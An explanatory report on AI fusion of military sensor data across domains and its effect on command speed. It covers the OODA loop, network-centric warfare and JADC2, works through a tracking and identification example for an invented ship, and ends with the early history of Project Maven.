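# AI fusion of sensor data across military domains and its effect on the speed of command

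## Sensor fusion, command and control, and the argument for speed

Sensor fusion combines reports from several sensors into one estimate of what is where, with a measure of its certainty. In 1940 the Royal Air Force did this by hand. Plotters took telephone reports from radar stations and ground observers and moved counters across a map table, and controllers sent up fighters based on what the table showed. Armed forces now do the same work across five domains (land, sea, air, space and cyberspace). A growing share of it is done by machine learning, software that learns from examples how to identify a ship in a photograph or judge that two reports concern the same vehicle.

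Militaries are interested in AI sensor fusion mainly because it could save time. If a report of a moving enemy column reaches a commander an hour late, the position it gives is out of date. Advocates argue that the side that fuses its data faster will decide and strike before an opponent who relies on people to read the data can react. Critics reply that the same speed weakens checking and leaves leaders less time to stop a crisis.

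### What the sensors report

Every kind of sensor leaves something out. A satellite photograph shows shape and position at one instant, but cloud can hide the scene and the next pass may be hours away. Satellite radar works through cloud and at night, though its images take training to read. The radar on a warship or aircraft gives distance, direction and often speed, but seldom identity. A radio intercept can reveal the type of transmitter and a rough bearing, but only while the enemy is transmitting. Merchant ships broadcast their name, position and course by transponder, which the captain can switch off or falsify. On land, the data comes from cameras, ground radars and soldiers' reports. In cyberspace, it comes from network logs, which record which machine contacted which other machine, when, and how much data moved, though a log entry may not correspond to any physical location.

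Militaries combine sources to fill the gaps in each, and they automate the work because there is so much data. In his *2025 HASC Testimony on National Security Space Programs*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth (2025), then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Congress of a "data deluge". NGA, which analyses imagery for the US government, delivered more than 325 million unclassified images to users in 2024, he reported. Studying each for ten minutes would take some 30,000 people a full working year, and that is about twice the agency's staff. The total may count some images more than once, but it excludes classified ones. NGA began a modernisation programme in 2023 to cope with a near tripling of the data reaching its analysts, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. The supply is still growing, as the National Reconnaissance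 Office, which builds and runs US spy satellites, added more than 200 of them in two years, according to its director, Chris Scolese (2026), in *Leveraging AI to Develop and Operate The World's Best Space-Based ISR Capabilities*.

Besides reading each item, somebody has to work out which radar contact goes with which transponder signal and which photograph. A hundred contacts and a hundred signals make ten thousand possible pairs. In *Remarks as delivered by NGA Director* (2024), Whitworth described the goal for ships in the Indo-Pacific as "every ship, every day."

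Scolese's speech gives an early example of the benefits of sensor fusion. After the attacks of September 2001, insurgents killed many American soldiers with nearly invisible roadside bombs. His office's Red Dot programme combined intercepted signals with satellite imagery to mark the probable positions of bombs in near real time, so that troops could avoid them and call a disposal team. Scolese credits the programme with saving "countless lives", but does not say how often the marked positions were wrong.

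### Tracks, command and the kill chain

The basic product of fusion is the track, a running record of one object's estimated position, movement and identity. Each new report updates the track, which becomes less certain if no reports arrive for a long time. Commanders act on a picture made up of many tracks on one map.

Command and control, or C2, covers the people, procedures and systems through which commanders understand a situation, decide what to do and direct forces. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the US Army's research laboratory, defines command as the authoritative act of deciding and ordering, and control as monitoring what follows and influencing it through direction and feedback.

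The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. It is only part of targeting, which also includes setting objectives and building target lists. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) divides targeting into setting objectives, building target lists and choosing means, carrying out the attack, and assessing it. According to the paper, these phases overlap in practice and run backwards as well as forwards. A decision to use force can therefore begin when an analyst puts a building on a list, long before anyone fires.

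Decision-support systems sort information or propose options while a person keeps the decision. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish three functions of this software: describing (such as flagging a vehicle in a video), predicting (such as where enemy troops will go next) and recommending (such as which target to attack, and with what). An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without further human input, so a false identification can kill directly. With decision support, an error causes harm only if a person acts on it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, weakens this safeguard. Blanchard and Bruun use the term "passive approver" for a person who formally holds the decision but approves every recommendation.

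### Boyd's loop

Nearly every argument for speed in command goes back to John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force fighter pilot who spent his retirement giving briefings on why some armies beat others. He started from air combat. In the slides that Air University Press published as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), Boyd wanted a fighter that could lose and regain energy more quickly than its opponent, so that its pilot could change manoeuvre before the opposing pilot had adjusted to the last one. He then argued more generally that, to win, one should operate "at a faster tempo or rhythm" than the adversary or, better, get inside the adversary's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. The aim was to compress one's own time and stretch out the enemy's, until the enemy's picture of events no longer matched reality and he began to over- and under-react.

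Boyd's later briefing on command, *Organic Design for Command and Control* (1987), makes it hard to maintain that the quicker side wins, although those slides support that reading when taken alone. In the briefing, he equated the OODA loop with the command-and-control loop and called orientation its most important part. By orientation he meant the images and impressions through which people make sense of the world. These come from heritage, culture, experience and the situation as it unfolds. Orientation shapes what people look for, which options they see and how they act, so two officers can interpret the same screen differently.

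The same briefing opens by attacking the kind of project that AI fusion has become. After failures such as the evacuation of Saigon and the attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran, the military had responded with more sensors, more computers and "more and better fusion centers". Boyd thought the solution was shared experience and trust rather than hardware, so that commanders and subordinates would read a situation alike and need fewer messages. One of his examples, taken from the historian Martin van Creveld, was the Israeli general Yeshayahu Gavish in the war of June 1967. Gavish also fused information from several sources, using each to check the others. He had radio links, air reconnaissance and a signals staff who listened to his divisions' networks around the clock, but he also flew from unit to unit to meet subordinates face to face and sometimes listened to their radio traffic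 himself. Once, by his account, he caught an "entirely false" impression of the battle taking hold at a subordinate's headquarters.

Those who adopted the acronym took up little of this. Major Robert Polk's *A Critique of the Boyd Theory* found that most of the US services, with the exception of the Marine Corps, used the four steps simply to describe command and control. Yet even a Marine general, Charles Krulak, summed up the lesson as "compressing time, using time as an ally", in a quotation that opens the journal article *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*. Boyd is partly to blame. He was still describing the loop as a plain sequence in 1989, according to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, a post on the website of his former collaborator Chet Richards, and he sketched the fuller version only in the 1990s.

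### From network-centric warfare to "speed wins"

In the late 1990s the US Navy turned the argument for speed into a programme called network-centric warfare. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Network-centric warfare 21st century* takes its definition from a 1999 book by David Alberts, John Garstka and Frederick Stein: gaining combat power by "networking sensors, decision makers, and shooters". Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski (1999), in his *Statement before the House Armed Services Committee*, called the result "speed of command". In his account, a force that knows more and acts on that knowledge faster changes the situation so quickly that it leaves the enemy without alternatives.

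Cebrowski described a weapon that, fired at a moving target at longer range, would still hit with a probability of about 0.6 if command and control took no time. With a delay of 13 minutes or more, the probability fell so low that the weapon was nearly useless, and he told Congress that such delays were common. This is plausible, because a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers almost 9 kilometres in 13 minutes, and the area in which it might be grows with the square of the delay. He also cited a naval experiment off Korea in October 1998 that mixed real and simulated forces. In it, the Navy passed its sensor data directly to Army helicopters, as well as up the chain of command, to stop hundreds of North Korean special-forces boats. The number of boats that got through unengaged fell by a factor of ten, with 15 percent fewer forces.

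According to AFCEA's summary, the Defense Department told Congress in 2001 that a strong network improves information sharing, which improves the quality of information and shared awareness. In this theory, shared awareness then lets units coordinate themselves and speeds up command, and all of this raises effectiveness "dramatically". Each step is an empirical claim, and the theory had early doubters. In *War Isn't A Rational Business*, Colonel T. X. Hammes responded to an article by Cebrowski and Garstka that had predicted, partly from business studies, total dominance for whoever owned such networks. Edward Smith observed in *Network-Centric Warfare* that talk of getting inside the enemy's OODA loop still didn't explain exactly what the network contributed to warfare.

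The next version, Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), was a broader plan to connect the sensors of all the US services in a single network. The Pentagon later added "Combined", for allies, making it CJADC2. The Congressional Research Service's *Report to Congress on Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022), carried by USNI News, relayed the Pentagon's comparison with Uber, in which the network would match targets with weapons as the app matches riders with drivers. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) reduced Boyd's four steps to "sense", "make sense" and "act". Sensing covers collecting and integrating data from every domain, making sense covers analysis and prediction, and acting covers both the decision and its delivery. Under the strategy, AI would speed up the commander's decision cycle, and US forces would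 "act inside an adversary's decision cycle". This greatly reduces the role of orientation, which in Boyd's account shapes all the other steps and here, as "make sense", is a stage that data passes through.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed an AI strategy for the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War (2026). One of its headings is "Speed Wins". Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly is a greater danger to the department than "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research usually means how far a system does what its makers and users intend. He ordered monthly reports on cycle times and wanted new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. One of the strategy's seven lead projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain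 execution".

Much of the speed in this document is speed of adoption, meaning how fast the department buys, approves and updates software, which differs from speed of command but affects it and is affected by it. Hegseth listed testing and evaluation among the "blockers". In a speech that month, reported in Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department would now treat barriers in testing as operational risks. With less testing, commanders get a fusion system sooner but have less evidence of how often it is wrong.

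### Four claims

The argument for speed runs together several claims that can be true or false separately:

1. Fusion shortens the time from observation to understanding.
2. Faster understanding shortens the whole cycle, from observation to action.
3. The side with the shorter cycle acts before an opponent who depends on people can respond.
4. When both sides speed up, leaders have less time in a crisis.

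The claim about understanding comes from the people who run the sensors. Whitworth testified that NGA Maven, his agency's programme for applying AI to imagery, had cut targeting workflows by "as much as 80 percent", and that in one exercise a targeting cell had cut its time from hours to minutes. Both figures are best cases reported by the agency that owns the programme. The exercise figure also covers everything from sensing to engagement, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from fusion.

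When the JADC2 summary came out, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the plan was about "dramatically increasing the speed of information sharing and decision making", as C4ISRNET reported in *Pentagon's JADC2 strategy focuses on approach* (2022). Army staffs plan in seven sequential steps, from receiving a mission to issuing orders. According to McDowell and colleagues, software would speed this up by drafting and analysing many courses of action (proposed plans for dealing with a military problem) at the same time, which would let staffs run several of those steps at once.

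Cebrowski's "locking out" is the classic form of the claim about the opponent. Elise Annett gives the current form in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (2026), an essay for the US National Defense University. She argues that events across all the domains now move faster than unaided human thought can follow, and that a side that uses AI to fuse data and weigh options can "foreclose adaptive response".

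The argument that faster command could destabilize crises comes mostly from critics. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns in *Artificial intelligence in military domain* that military AI could accelerate the pace and scale of warfare and reduce human control over force. Its first concern is civilians, but the warning is easily extended to crises between states. Annett, who writes as an advocate, also expects decision-making AI to "compress opportunities for political intervention", and therefore wants commanders to measure how well they can control escalation. Such speed threatens crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first. If a fast first strike can prevent retaliation, each side has a reason to launch one.

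The third and fourth claims are therefore in tension. An advantage over an opponent that depends on humans lasts only as long as that dependence. Once both sides have fast systems, the advantage may disappear, but neither side regains the lost time.

### Where the time goes

How much faster understanding shortens the cycle depends on how much of the cycle was spent on understanding. The example below divides the cycle into five parts and uses invented times, in minutes, for a case in which software cuts processing time by 80 percent and changes nothing else.

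| Part | What happens | Minutes before | Minutes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | A sensor gets into position and records something | 20 | 20 |
| Transmission | The data travels to whoever will work on it | 5 | 5 |
| Processing | Software and analysts turn data into tracks and a picture | 30 | 6 |
| Decision | People weigh the picture and the options, and give an order | 25 | 25 |
| Action | Units receive the order and carry it out | 10 | 10 |
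| Total | | 90 | 66 |

Cutting processing time by 80 percent shortens the whole sequence by 27 percent, and even instant processing would leave an hour. Adding satellites shortens a different stage, collection, because one of them passes overhead sooner. The gain off Korea in 1998 seems to have come largely from faster transmission, since the Navy's data no longer had to go up one chain of command and down another. For the decision itself, the Department of Defense foresaw "pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities", under which senior leaders decide in advance what subordinates may do when a given event occurs. This saves minutes, but the leaders must decide before anyone knows the particulars.

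The same division can be used to calculate deliberation time, the time left for people to weigh a decision. If leaders must act within some period after the first sign of an attack, their deliberation time is that period minus the time for collection, transmission, processing and action. Fusion that saves 24 minutes gives them 24 more minutes to think, provided the deadline stays the same and they don't act sooner. If the opponent's own faster cycle brings the deadline forward by 40 minutes, they have 16 fewer minutes than before. Advocates and critics can both be right about the same system because advocates tend to focus on the minutes saved and critics on the deadline.

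### Speed and judgement

The main conceptual objection is that speed helps only if the judgement is right. Boyd made a version of it himself, warning that rapidity without harmony and initiative leads to confusion and eventually chaos. Richards (2020), in *Boyd's OODA Loop*, cites research on lean development which found that a carmaker can shorten the design process by ensuring that decisions never need revisiting, which may mean making them later. Similarly, a staff that halves its decision time from 20 minutes to 10, but then has to start again half the time, needs two attempts on average and gains nothing. Even this assumes that somebody notices the mistake while it can still be undone. Unlike an error in a car design, a missile strike on the wrong building cannot be reversed.

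Some of the slowness in staff work may also be useful. McDowell and colleagues, who want faster planning, point out that staffs repeat themselves, restate ideas and discuss them in groups because this builds the understanding and trust that keep a large force working together. They warn that attempts to introduce new technology often replace these practices.

Advocates can fairly reply that accuracy depends partly on timeliness, because a late picture of a moving target is wrong. Cebrowski's definition of information superiority included relevance and accuracy as well as timeliness. Good fusion might both speed up and improve a commander's orientation by showing the report that contradicts the others. A staff could also use the minutes it saves for checking.

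Annett expects orientation, the part of the loop that Boyd cared about most, to become "increasingly machine-mediated". But Scolese, whose office is building fusion software, told his audience that these systems often work from measurements that nature or an enemy has obscured, and that their answers are "not always immediately verifiable".

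## How reports from different sensors are combined: one ship, worked through

An invented ship, 120 metres long, crosses a busy strait at 15 knots with its transponder off. At 06:00 a radar satellite records an image of the strait. A minute later a radio-intercept station with antennas at two points on the coast picks up the ship's radar and estimates its position from where the two bearings cross. At 06:40 a drone arrives and films a grey hull through haze. None of these reports contains a name. Fusion software has to work out whether they concern the same ship, where it is now and whether it is a warship. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled software for intelligence, targeting and command, draws on many more sources, but three are enough to show how fusion works and where it goes wrong.

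Engineers often describe this work with a model that a US defence group, the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), devised in the late 1980s. The model divides fusion into levels according to what the software estimates. The table follows the version in *Evolution of the JDL Model* (Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues, 2023).

| Level | What the software estimates | For this ship |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Signals and features | Bright pixels in the radar image, the pulse pattern of the ship's radar |
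| 1 | Individual objects | Position, course, type |
| 2 | Situations | Whether the ship is sailing in company with others |
| 3 | Outcomes | Where it is heading and what it could attack |
| 4 | The fusion system itself | Whether the satellite's positions have begun to drift |

Some researchers add a level 5 for the people who use the system. The numbering makes the levels look like steps that must be done in order, which Steinberg and colleagues call misleading. A judgement about the situation can help to identify a single ship, and a neural network may go straight from raw measurements to an assessment of the situation, which may leave no track for anyone to check.

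### Finding the ship in the image

In a radar image of the sea, steel hulls usually appear as bright spots, but so do some waves and rocks. Older detectors flag pixels that stand out from the surrounding noise, while neural networks learn from labelled examples. In *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets*, Paltrinieri, Diecidue and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to find ships and estimate their length, width and type. On a standard collection of sharp images, it scored 86 percent on F1, a measure that falls with both missed ships and false alarms. On a small set of coarser images with 10-metre pixels, it scored 80 percent, and its average error in length rose from about 8 to 18 percent.

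That error matters because silence is suspicious only if the ship has a duty to transmit. International rules require transponders on passenger ships and on other ships above 300 gross tons that are on international voyages. The software therefore needs the tonnage, which it infers from length, width and type. When Paltrinieri and colleagues gave their tonnage model the true dimensions, it was off by 14 percent on average. With the dimensions the network had estimated, it was off by 58 percent, which could make the software flag a small boat that has no duty to transmit.

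Training data cause a subtler problem. To label radar images cheaply, researchers match them with transponder records. Vinge, Belenguer-Plomer and colleagues (2026) did this for twelve US ports in *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness using Latent Space Representations*, and point out that ships not transmitting at the time end up among the examples of empty sea. The network therefore learns partly from mislabelled images of dark ships.

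A missing transponder signal doesn't prove that the transponder is off. Where traffic is dense, a satellite may receive several ships' messages at once and lose some of them, according to *Space-based Global Maritime Surveillance. Part I* (2020).

### One clock and one map

At 15 knots the ship covers 463 metres in the minute between the satellite image and the radio intercept, so the software has to move the position from the image forward along the ship's likely course before comparing the two. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) stresses using the time the sensor took the measurement, which may be well before the report arrived. For late reports it recommends keeping a short history, so that the software can go back to the moment of measurement, insert the report and recalculate everything since. If a report is older than the stored history,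 the software has to discard it or give it less weight.

Reported positions also need correcting. If a drone camera's mounting is off by one degree, a ship 10 km away appears about 175 metres from its true position. Radar satellites misplace moving ships because the processing treats the scene as still. The ship appears shifted along the satellite's path, in one case described in *FastSAR* (2026) by about 100 metres for each metre per second of speed along the radar's line of sight. In that image, what was probably a ship appeared on the bank of a navigation channel, 194 metres from its likely position in the water. If half of the invented ship's speed were along the line of sight, the same satellite would misplace it by almost 400 metres.

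Averaging many such reports doesn't help if they are all off in the same direction. Gammelli and colleagues suggest having the software estimate this kind of constant error along with the position. This works only if another sensor, without the same error, provides a comparison.

### Do the reports concern the same ship?

Suppose that after these corrections the satellite's position and the radio station's position lie 500 metres apart. The satellite's typical error (its standard deviation) is 300 metres on each axis, east–west and north–south, and the radio station's is 400 metres. The software compares the gap with the errors:

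d² = 500² / (300² + 400²) = 250,000 / 250,000 = 1

This is the normalised squared distance, d². If both reports are of the same ship and the stated errors are right, d² is below 9.21 in 99 percent of cases, so trackers often use 9.21 as the limit. The value for these two reports is well below this limit, which, with these errors, allows a gap of up to about 1.5 km between the reported positions.

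The 99 percent limit means that the software rejects no more than one true pair in a hundred. It is not the probability that the reports belong together, because any other vessel within 1.5 km of the radio position would pass as well. If the radar image also showed a trawler 1,000 metres from the radio position, its d² would be 4. Assuming bell-shaped (Gaussian) errors, the nearer ship fits the radio report 4.5 times as well as the trawler. If one of the two is the source, the probability that it is the nearer ship is therefore 82 percent.

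The simplest trackers choose the set of pairs with the smallest total distance and discard the alternatives. Gammelli and colleagues describe two methods that are more cautious. Probabilistic data association updates the track with a mixture of the candidates, weighted by probability, and widens the error estimate to reflect the uncertainty. Multiple-hypothesis tracking keeps both possibilities until later reports make one of them implausible, which takes more computing and may leave the operator waiting for an answer.

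In *Pairing AIS with RF*, Grimm, Jongman and colleagues (2026) measured how often such matching succeeds. They used transponder tracks of cargo ships off the United States and simulated satellite radio detections of those ships, with errors of about a kilometre and gaps of three to four hours between passes. In most cases only one ship was near enough to be a candidate. When there were two to nine candidates, choosing the nearest track identified the right ship 63 percent of the time. An elaborate statistical model reached 86 percent, and a simple rule that added the scaled distance and time gap reached 90 percent without any training.

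The simulation also left out the tracks of a fifth of the ships, to imitate vessels with their transponders off. For 70 percent of the detections from these ships, the software found no candidate nearby and correctly left them unmatched. For the other 30 percent, another ship was close enough to be mistaken for the source. Scores based on the simple rule separated these cases from true matches fairly well but not perfectly. The simulation had no false alarms or missed detections, so matching would be harder in a real strait.

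### Where the ship is

Once the software has joined the two reports, it averages them and gives more weight to the more accurate one. Each weight is proportional to 1 divided by the squared error:

- satellite: (1/300²) / (1/300² + 1/400²) = 0.64
- radio station: (1/400²) / (1/300² + 1/400²) = 0.36
- combined error: 1 / √(1/300² + 1/400²) = 240 metres

The combined estimate therefore lies 180 metres from the position reported by the satellite, on the line towards the one reported by the radio station. Its error is 240 metres, smaller than either sensor's alone, so even the less accurate report improved the estimate.

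The Kalman filter repeats this step each time a report arrives. Between reports it predicts where the ship should be. Written for one axis, with x for position, v for speed, t for the time since the last report, and P and V for the squared errors of position and speed (assumed unrelated), it works like this:

1. Predict the position: x′ = x + v·t
2. Enlarge the error: P′ = P + t²·V + Q, where Q allows for turns and changes of speed
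3. Set the weight of the new report: K = P′ / (P′ + R), where R is the squared error of that report
4. Correct the position: x = x′ + K·(z − x′), where z is the reported position
5. Reduce the error: P = (1 − K)·P′

With P′ = 300² and R = 400², K is 0.36, and the filter gives the same 240 metres as before. The full version uses matrices to handle position and velocity on both axes together and to improve its estimate of speed from a series of positions. The filter assumes that errors roughly follow a bell curve and that ships mostly hold their course and speed. A captain who expects to be tracked can break the second assumption by turning.

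### What forty minutes do to a track

By the time the drone arrives at 06:40, the ship has moved about 18.5 km. If the drone's crew knew only the ship's old position and top speed, they would have to search a circle of more than 1,000 square kilometres. A map that still showed the ship at its old position, with an error circle of 240 metres, would be wrong by 77 times that distance.

Step 2 of the filter is meant to prevent this. If the course is known and the speed is uncertain by one knot, the error along the course grows to about 1.3 km in 40 minutes. If the drone then reports a position accurate to 50 metres, K exceeds 0.99 and the filter almost entirely discards the old position. But the larger error also means that the limit of 9.21 now admits vessels almost 4 km ahead of or behind the predicted position. This makes it easier to attach an old track to the wrong ship, and the resulting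 track looks recent and precise.

Software can narrow the search by guessing the ship's course from the first image. *HARBOR* (Dantas, Silva Filho and colleagues, 2026) finds the two ends of the hull and takes the brighter one for the stern, since the wake reflects radar. It then draws a cone of likely positions, using typical speeds for small, medium and large ships. These speeds come from 3,301 tracks recorded off the US mainland on a single day, so they describe ordinary coastal traffic and may not fit a warship that is trying to hide.

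A record of a building can become outdated when the building's use changes, as happened with the school in Minab, Iran. A formula for speed and distance won't detect this, because the building hasn't moved.

### Is it a warship?

For identity the software combines probabilities. Suppose that one in ten ships of this size in the strait is a warship, so the odds before any report are 1 to 9. The radio station picked up a type of radar that 60 percent of warships use and only 10 percent of other ships, which gives a likelihood ratio of 6. A classifier labels the drone's film "warship", as it does for 75 percent of real warships and 15 percent of other ships, for a ratio of 5. If the two reports are independent, the ratios multiply:

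(1/9) × 6 × 5 = 30/9, or a probability of 77 percent

The starting figure matters as much as the sensors do. Near a commercial port, where perhaps one ship in a hundred is a warship, the same reports would give a 23 percent chance that this ship is a warship. Somebody has to choose the starting figure, and an operator who sees only the result can't tell what it was.

### Counting the same evidence twice

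Suppose instead that an analyst labelled the film. The analyst could see little through the haze, so they wrote "probable warship" based on the radio report they had already read. The film then adds no evidence, and the correct odds are (1/9) × 6 = 2/3, a probability of 40 percent. Software that still multiplies by 5 shows 77 percent. Both cases look the same on the screen, with two sources in agreement.

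Double counting also makes positions seem more accurate than they are. If the satellite's report reaches a headquarters by two routes and the software treats the copies as independent, the position's apparent error falls from 300 metres to 212. With ten copies it falls to 95, though the extra copies add no information about the ship. A network as wide as CJADC2 adds many routes by which an old report can return under a new label.

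The cleanest remedy is to record where each report came from and count every observation once. Stations can also send only what their own measurements added to a shared starting estimate, instead of their whole conclusion. Gammelli and colleagues show that in simple cases this gives exactly the answer one centre would reach with all the raw data, provided the stations start from the same estimate.

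Where nobody can trace the overlap, engineers use covariance intersection. Ordinary fusion adds the full information from both reports, whereas covariance intersection shares out a fixed total between them:

- ordinary fusion: 1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂
- covariance intersection: 1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂, with ω between 0 and 1

The software picks the ω that gives the smallest error. For two copies of the satellite's report, any ω correctly gives 300 metres. For the satellite and the radio station, the best choice is ω = 1, which keeps the satellite's position and ignores the radio station's. If the two reports are independent, the commander gets an error of 300 metres when 240 would be justified.

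The method is more useful when the sensors are accurate in different directions. Suppose one sensor is accurate to 100 metres east–west and 1,000 metres north–south, and another is the reverse. Covariance intersection gives an error of about 141 metres in both directions, while ordinary fusion gives about 100. *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) deals with a variant for errors that are partly shared. All this applies to measurements such as position. For identity, the main protection is still to know what each person had read before writing a report.

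### Records without a position

Data from cyberspace often can't enter this process. Suppose that at 06:20 a shipping company's server logs a connection from a satellite internet terminal. The network address may lead only to the satellite operator's ground station, hundreds of kilometres from the ship. In that case the log doesn't give the terminal's position, so there is no distance to compare with the limit.

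Analysts use entity matching instead, which means deciding whether two records refer to the same ship, person or machine. Say the terminal's account is in the name "Meridian Star", and a shipping register lists a "MERIDIAN STAR II" among 1,000 ships that might be in the region. Before the names are compared, the odds that any one ship is the right one are 1 to 999. If names this similar are 200 times as common among true matches as among false ones, the probability for the MERIDIAN STAR II rises to 17 percent. If the dates of its port calls also fit the account's payments, and such a fit is 50 times as common among true matches as among false ones, the probability rises to 91 percent. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same as for the warship. The same danger arises if the company filled in both databases from one list, because the similar names are then much weaker evidence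 of a match.

Even then, matching the named ship's log to the unnamed track in the strait requires another link, such as the ship and the track both starting from the same port at the same hour.

Matching also requires each field to mean the same thing in every source. If one log uses local time and another uses universal time, a three-hour difference misplaces a ship moving at 15 knots by 83 km. Terminology can also cause confusion. Steinberg and colleagues recall that when the US Navy used the JDL model to integrate its command and combat systems, the terms "entity" and "object" became an issue, because software engineers call the real thing an entity and its representation in the machine an object. NATO members have agreed on a common data model for exchanging command-and-control information, partly to avoid such misunderstandings. The model makes records comparable but doesn't correct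 errors in them.

### What newer networks and language models add

The methods described so far combine finished reports. Many recent neural networks instead combine features, the intermediate numbers that a network computes before it identifies an object. A faint radar return and a faint trace of heat might each be too weak to report, but together they could reveal a ship. Gammelli and colleagues point out that once separate detectors have discarded both signals, there is little chance of recovering them. To prepare a network for the loss of a sensor, developers can leave out one kind of data at random during training.

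Vinge and colleagues tested TerraMind, a large network that IBM and the European Space Agency trained on several kinds of satellite data. They gave it only radar images, compressed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, which would make them much quicker to transmit. A simple classifier working from the compressed data compared patches of sea with and without a ship, and scored the patch with the ship higher 95 percent of the time. For ships over 100 metres long, half of the estimated positions were within about 300 metres of the true position. The predicted ship type was correct 62 percent of the time for the most common types, but the prediction depended heavily on the ship's length, so it would be little help in telling a 120-metre warship from a freighter of the same size. Half of the test patches contained ships, whereas most of the sea is empty, so false alarms would make up a larger share of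 detections in practice.

*DarkVesselNet* (Sharma, 2026) comes closer to a complete system. It combines radar images, photographs and gaps in transponder tracks into one probability that a ship is hiding. It also lists the reasons for its result, so an analyst could at least look for evidence that appears twice.

Language models can work on material that filters can't use, such as intercepted conversations and written reports. They can translate this material and pull out the names, dates and places used in entity matching. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) lists intelligence analysis and alerts about cyberattacks among the possible uses. Much of that list came from questioning Microsoft's Copilot, so it is weak evidence. After long questioning, Copilot's answers included the concession that real-time analysis was better left to other software and to professionals.

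*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) makes the stronger claim that agents built on language models could weigh conflicting sensors and decide what data to look for next. Kalman filters have weighed conflicting reports by their reliability for decades, so the paper is unfair to describe the alternative as a system that probably just displays the most confident sensor and counts how many others agree. Choosing what to look for next would be a bigger gain. An agent might notice that the ship's identification depends on one radio intercept and send the drone to check. But the paper does not test its argument, and language models could make double counting worse, since five differently worded summaries of one intercept are hard to recognise as copies.

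### Wrong confidence, jamming and decoys

The operator sees the result as a symbol on a map. Gammelli and colleagues advise that every message between systems include its uncertainty and the time of measurement. The same information belongs on the screen, because without it a red ship symbol looks the same at 40 percent confidence as at 77 percent, and the same one minute after the measurement as forty minutes after.

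A classifier's percentages help only if they are calibrated, meaning that 80 percent of the ships it rates as 80 percent likely to be warships are warships. Neural networks are often overconfident. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a number chosen on separate test data, which brings the percentages closer to the actual success rate. For positions, engineers check whether d² exceeds 9.21 in about one true match in a hundred. If d² exceeds 9.21 far more often, the stated errors are too small.

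If one sensor's error is understated, the error of the fused result will be understated too. Suppose the satellite's software reports an error of 100 metres when the real error is 300. The filter then gives the satellite a weight of 0.94 instead of 0.64 and calculates a combined error of 97 metres. The real combined error is about 283 metres, worse than the 240 that correct figures would have given. The mistake affects every later step, including the limit for matching the next report. Calibration also holds only while new data resemble the test data, and an enemy has good reason to make them differ.

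Crude jamming is easier to handle than false signals. A jammed sensor stops reporting or becomes erratic, its d² values rise, and the filter can give it less weight. Transponder messages have no authentication, so a ship can broadcast another's name and position. Someone who transmits false satellite-navigation signals can shift the reported positions of every drone and ship in an area. Because these positions shift together, they still agree with one another, and the usual test for a faulty sensor doesn't detect the error. This is another case of double counting, with the enemy as the common source. One defence is to look for many positions shifting together. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring* (2026) does this using the coherence between many vessels' reports. If the reported positions of twenty ships jump at the same moment, interference is a more likely cause than a simultaneous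 turn.

A decoy can make the identity estimate wrong in the same way. A barge with radar reflectors and a transmitter that copies a naval radar can fool both the satellite and the radio station. The ratio of 6 for the radio report was based on only 10 percent of other ships sending out such a signal. Decoys raise that share, but the software keeps using 10 percent until someone changes it. If the enemy sends out one convincing decoy for every warship, reports from sensors that the decoy can fool cannot justify a probability above 50 percent, however many sensors there are.

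## The Maven Smart System of the US military

The Maven Smart System gives US commanders one map that shows satellite images, drone video, radar contacts, intercepted signals and the positions of their own units. It grew out of a narrower attempt to automate the viewing of drone video. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some footage was never reviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

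### From drone video to targets in Ukraine

In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, approved Project Maven, which Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, ran until late 2021. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews and retells much of the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 history, *Project Maven*, which is based on hundreds of interviews. Before the approval, Cukor's team paid a startup $120,000 for a demonstration that put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared in a drone video. By the end of 2017 the project's algorithms were running in Somalia, where special-operations troops found them useless and disconnected them. The troops later found some use for the software, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. Even so, more than half of its detections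 were wrong.

In 2018 Google, one of the first contractors, decided not to renew its contract after employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company whose software US forces had used in Afghanistan since 2011, built a prototype that showed video, detections and other data together. The prototype became the Maven Smart System. The name "Maven" still covers more than the platform, including the computer-vision models that feed it.

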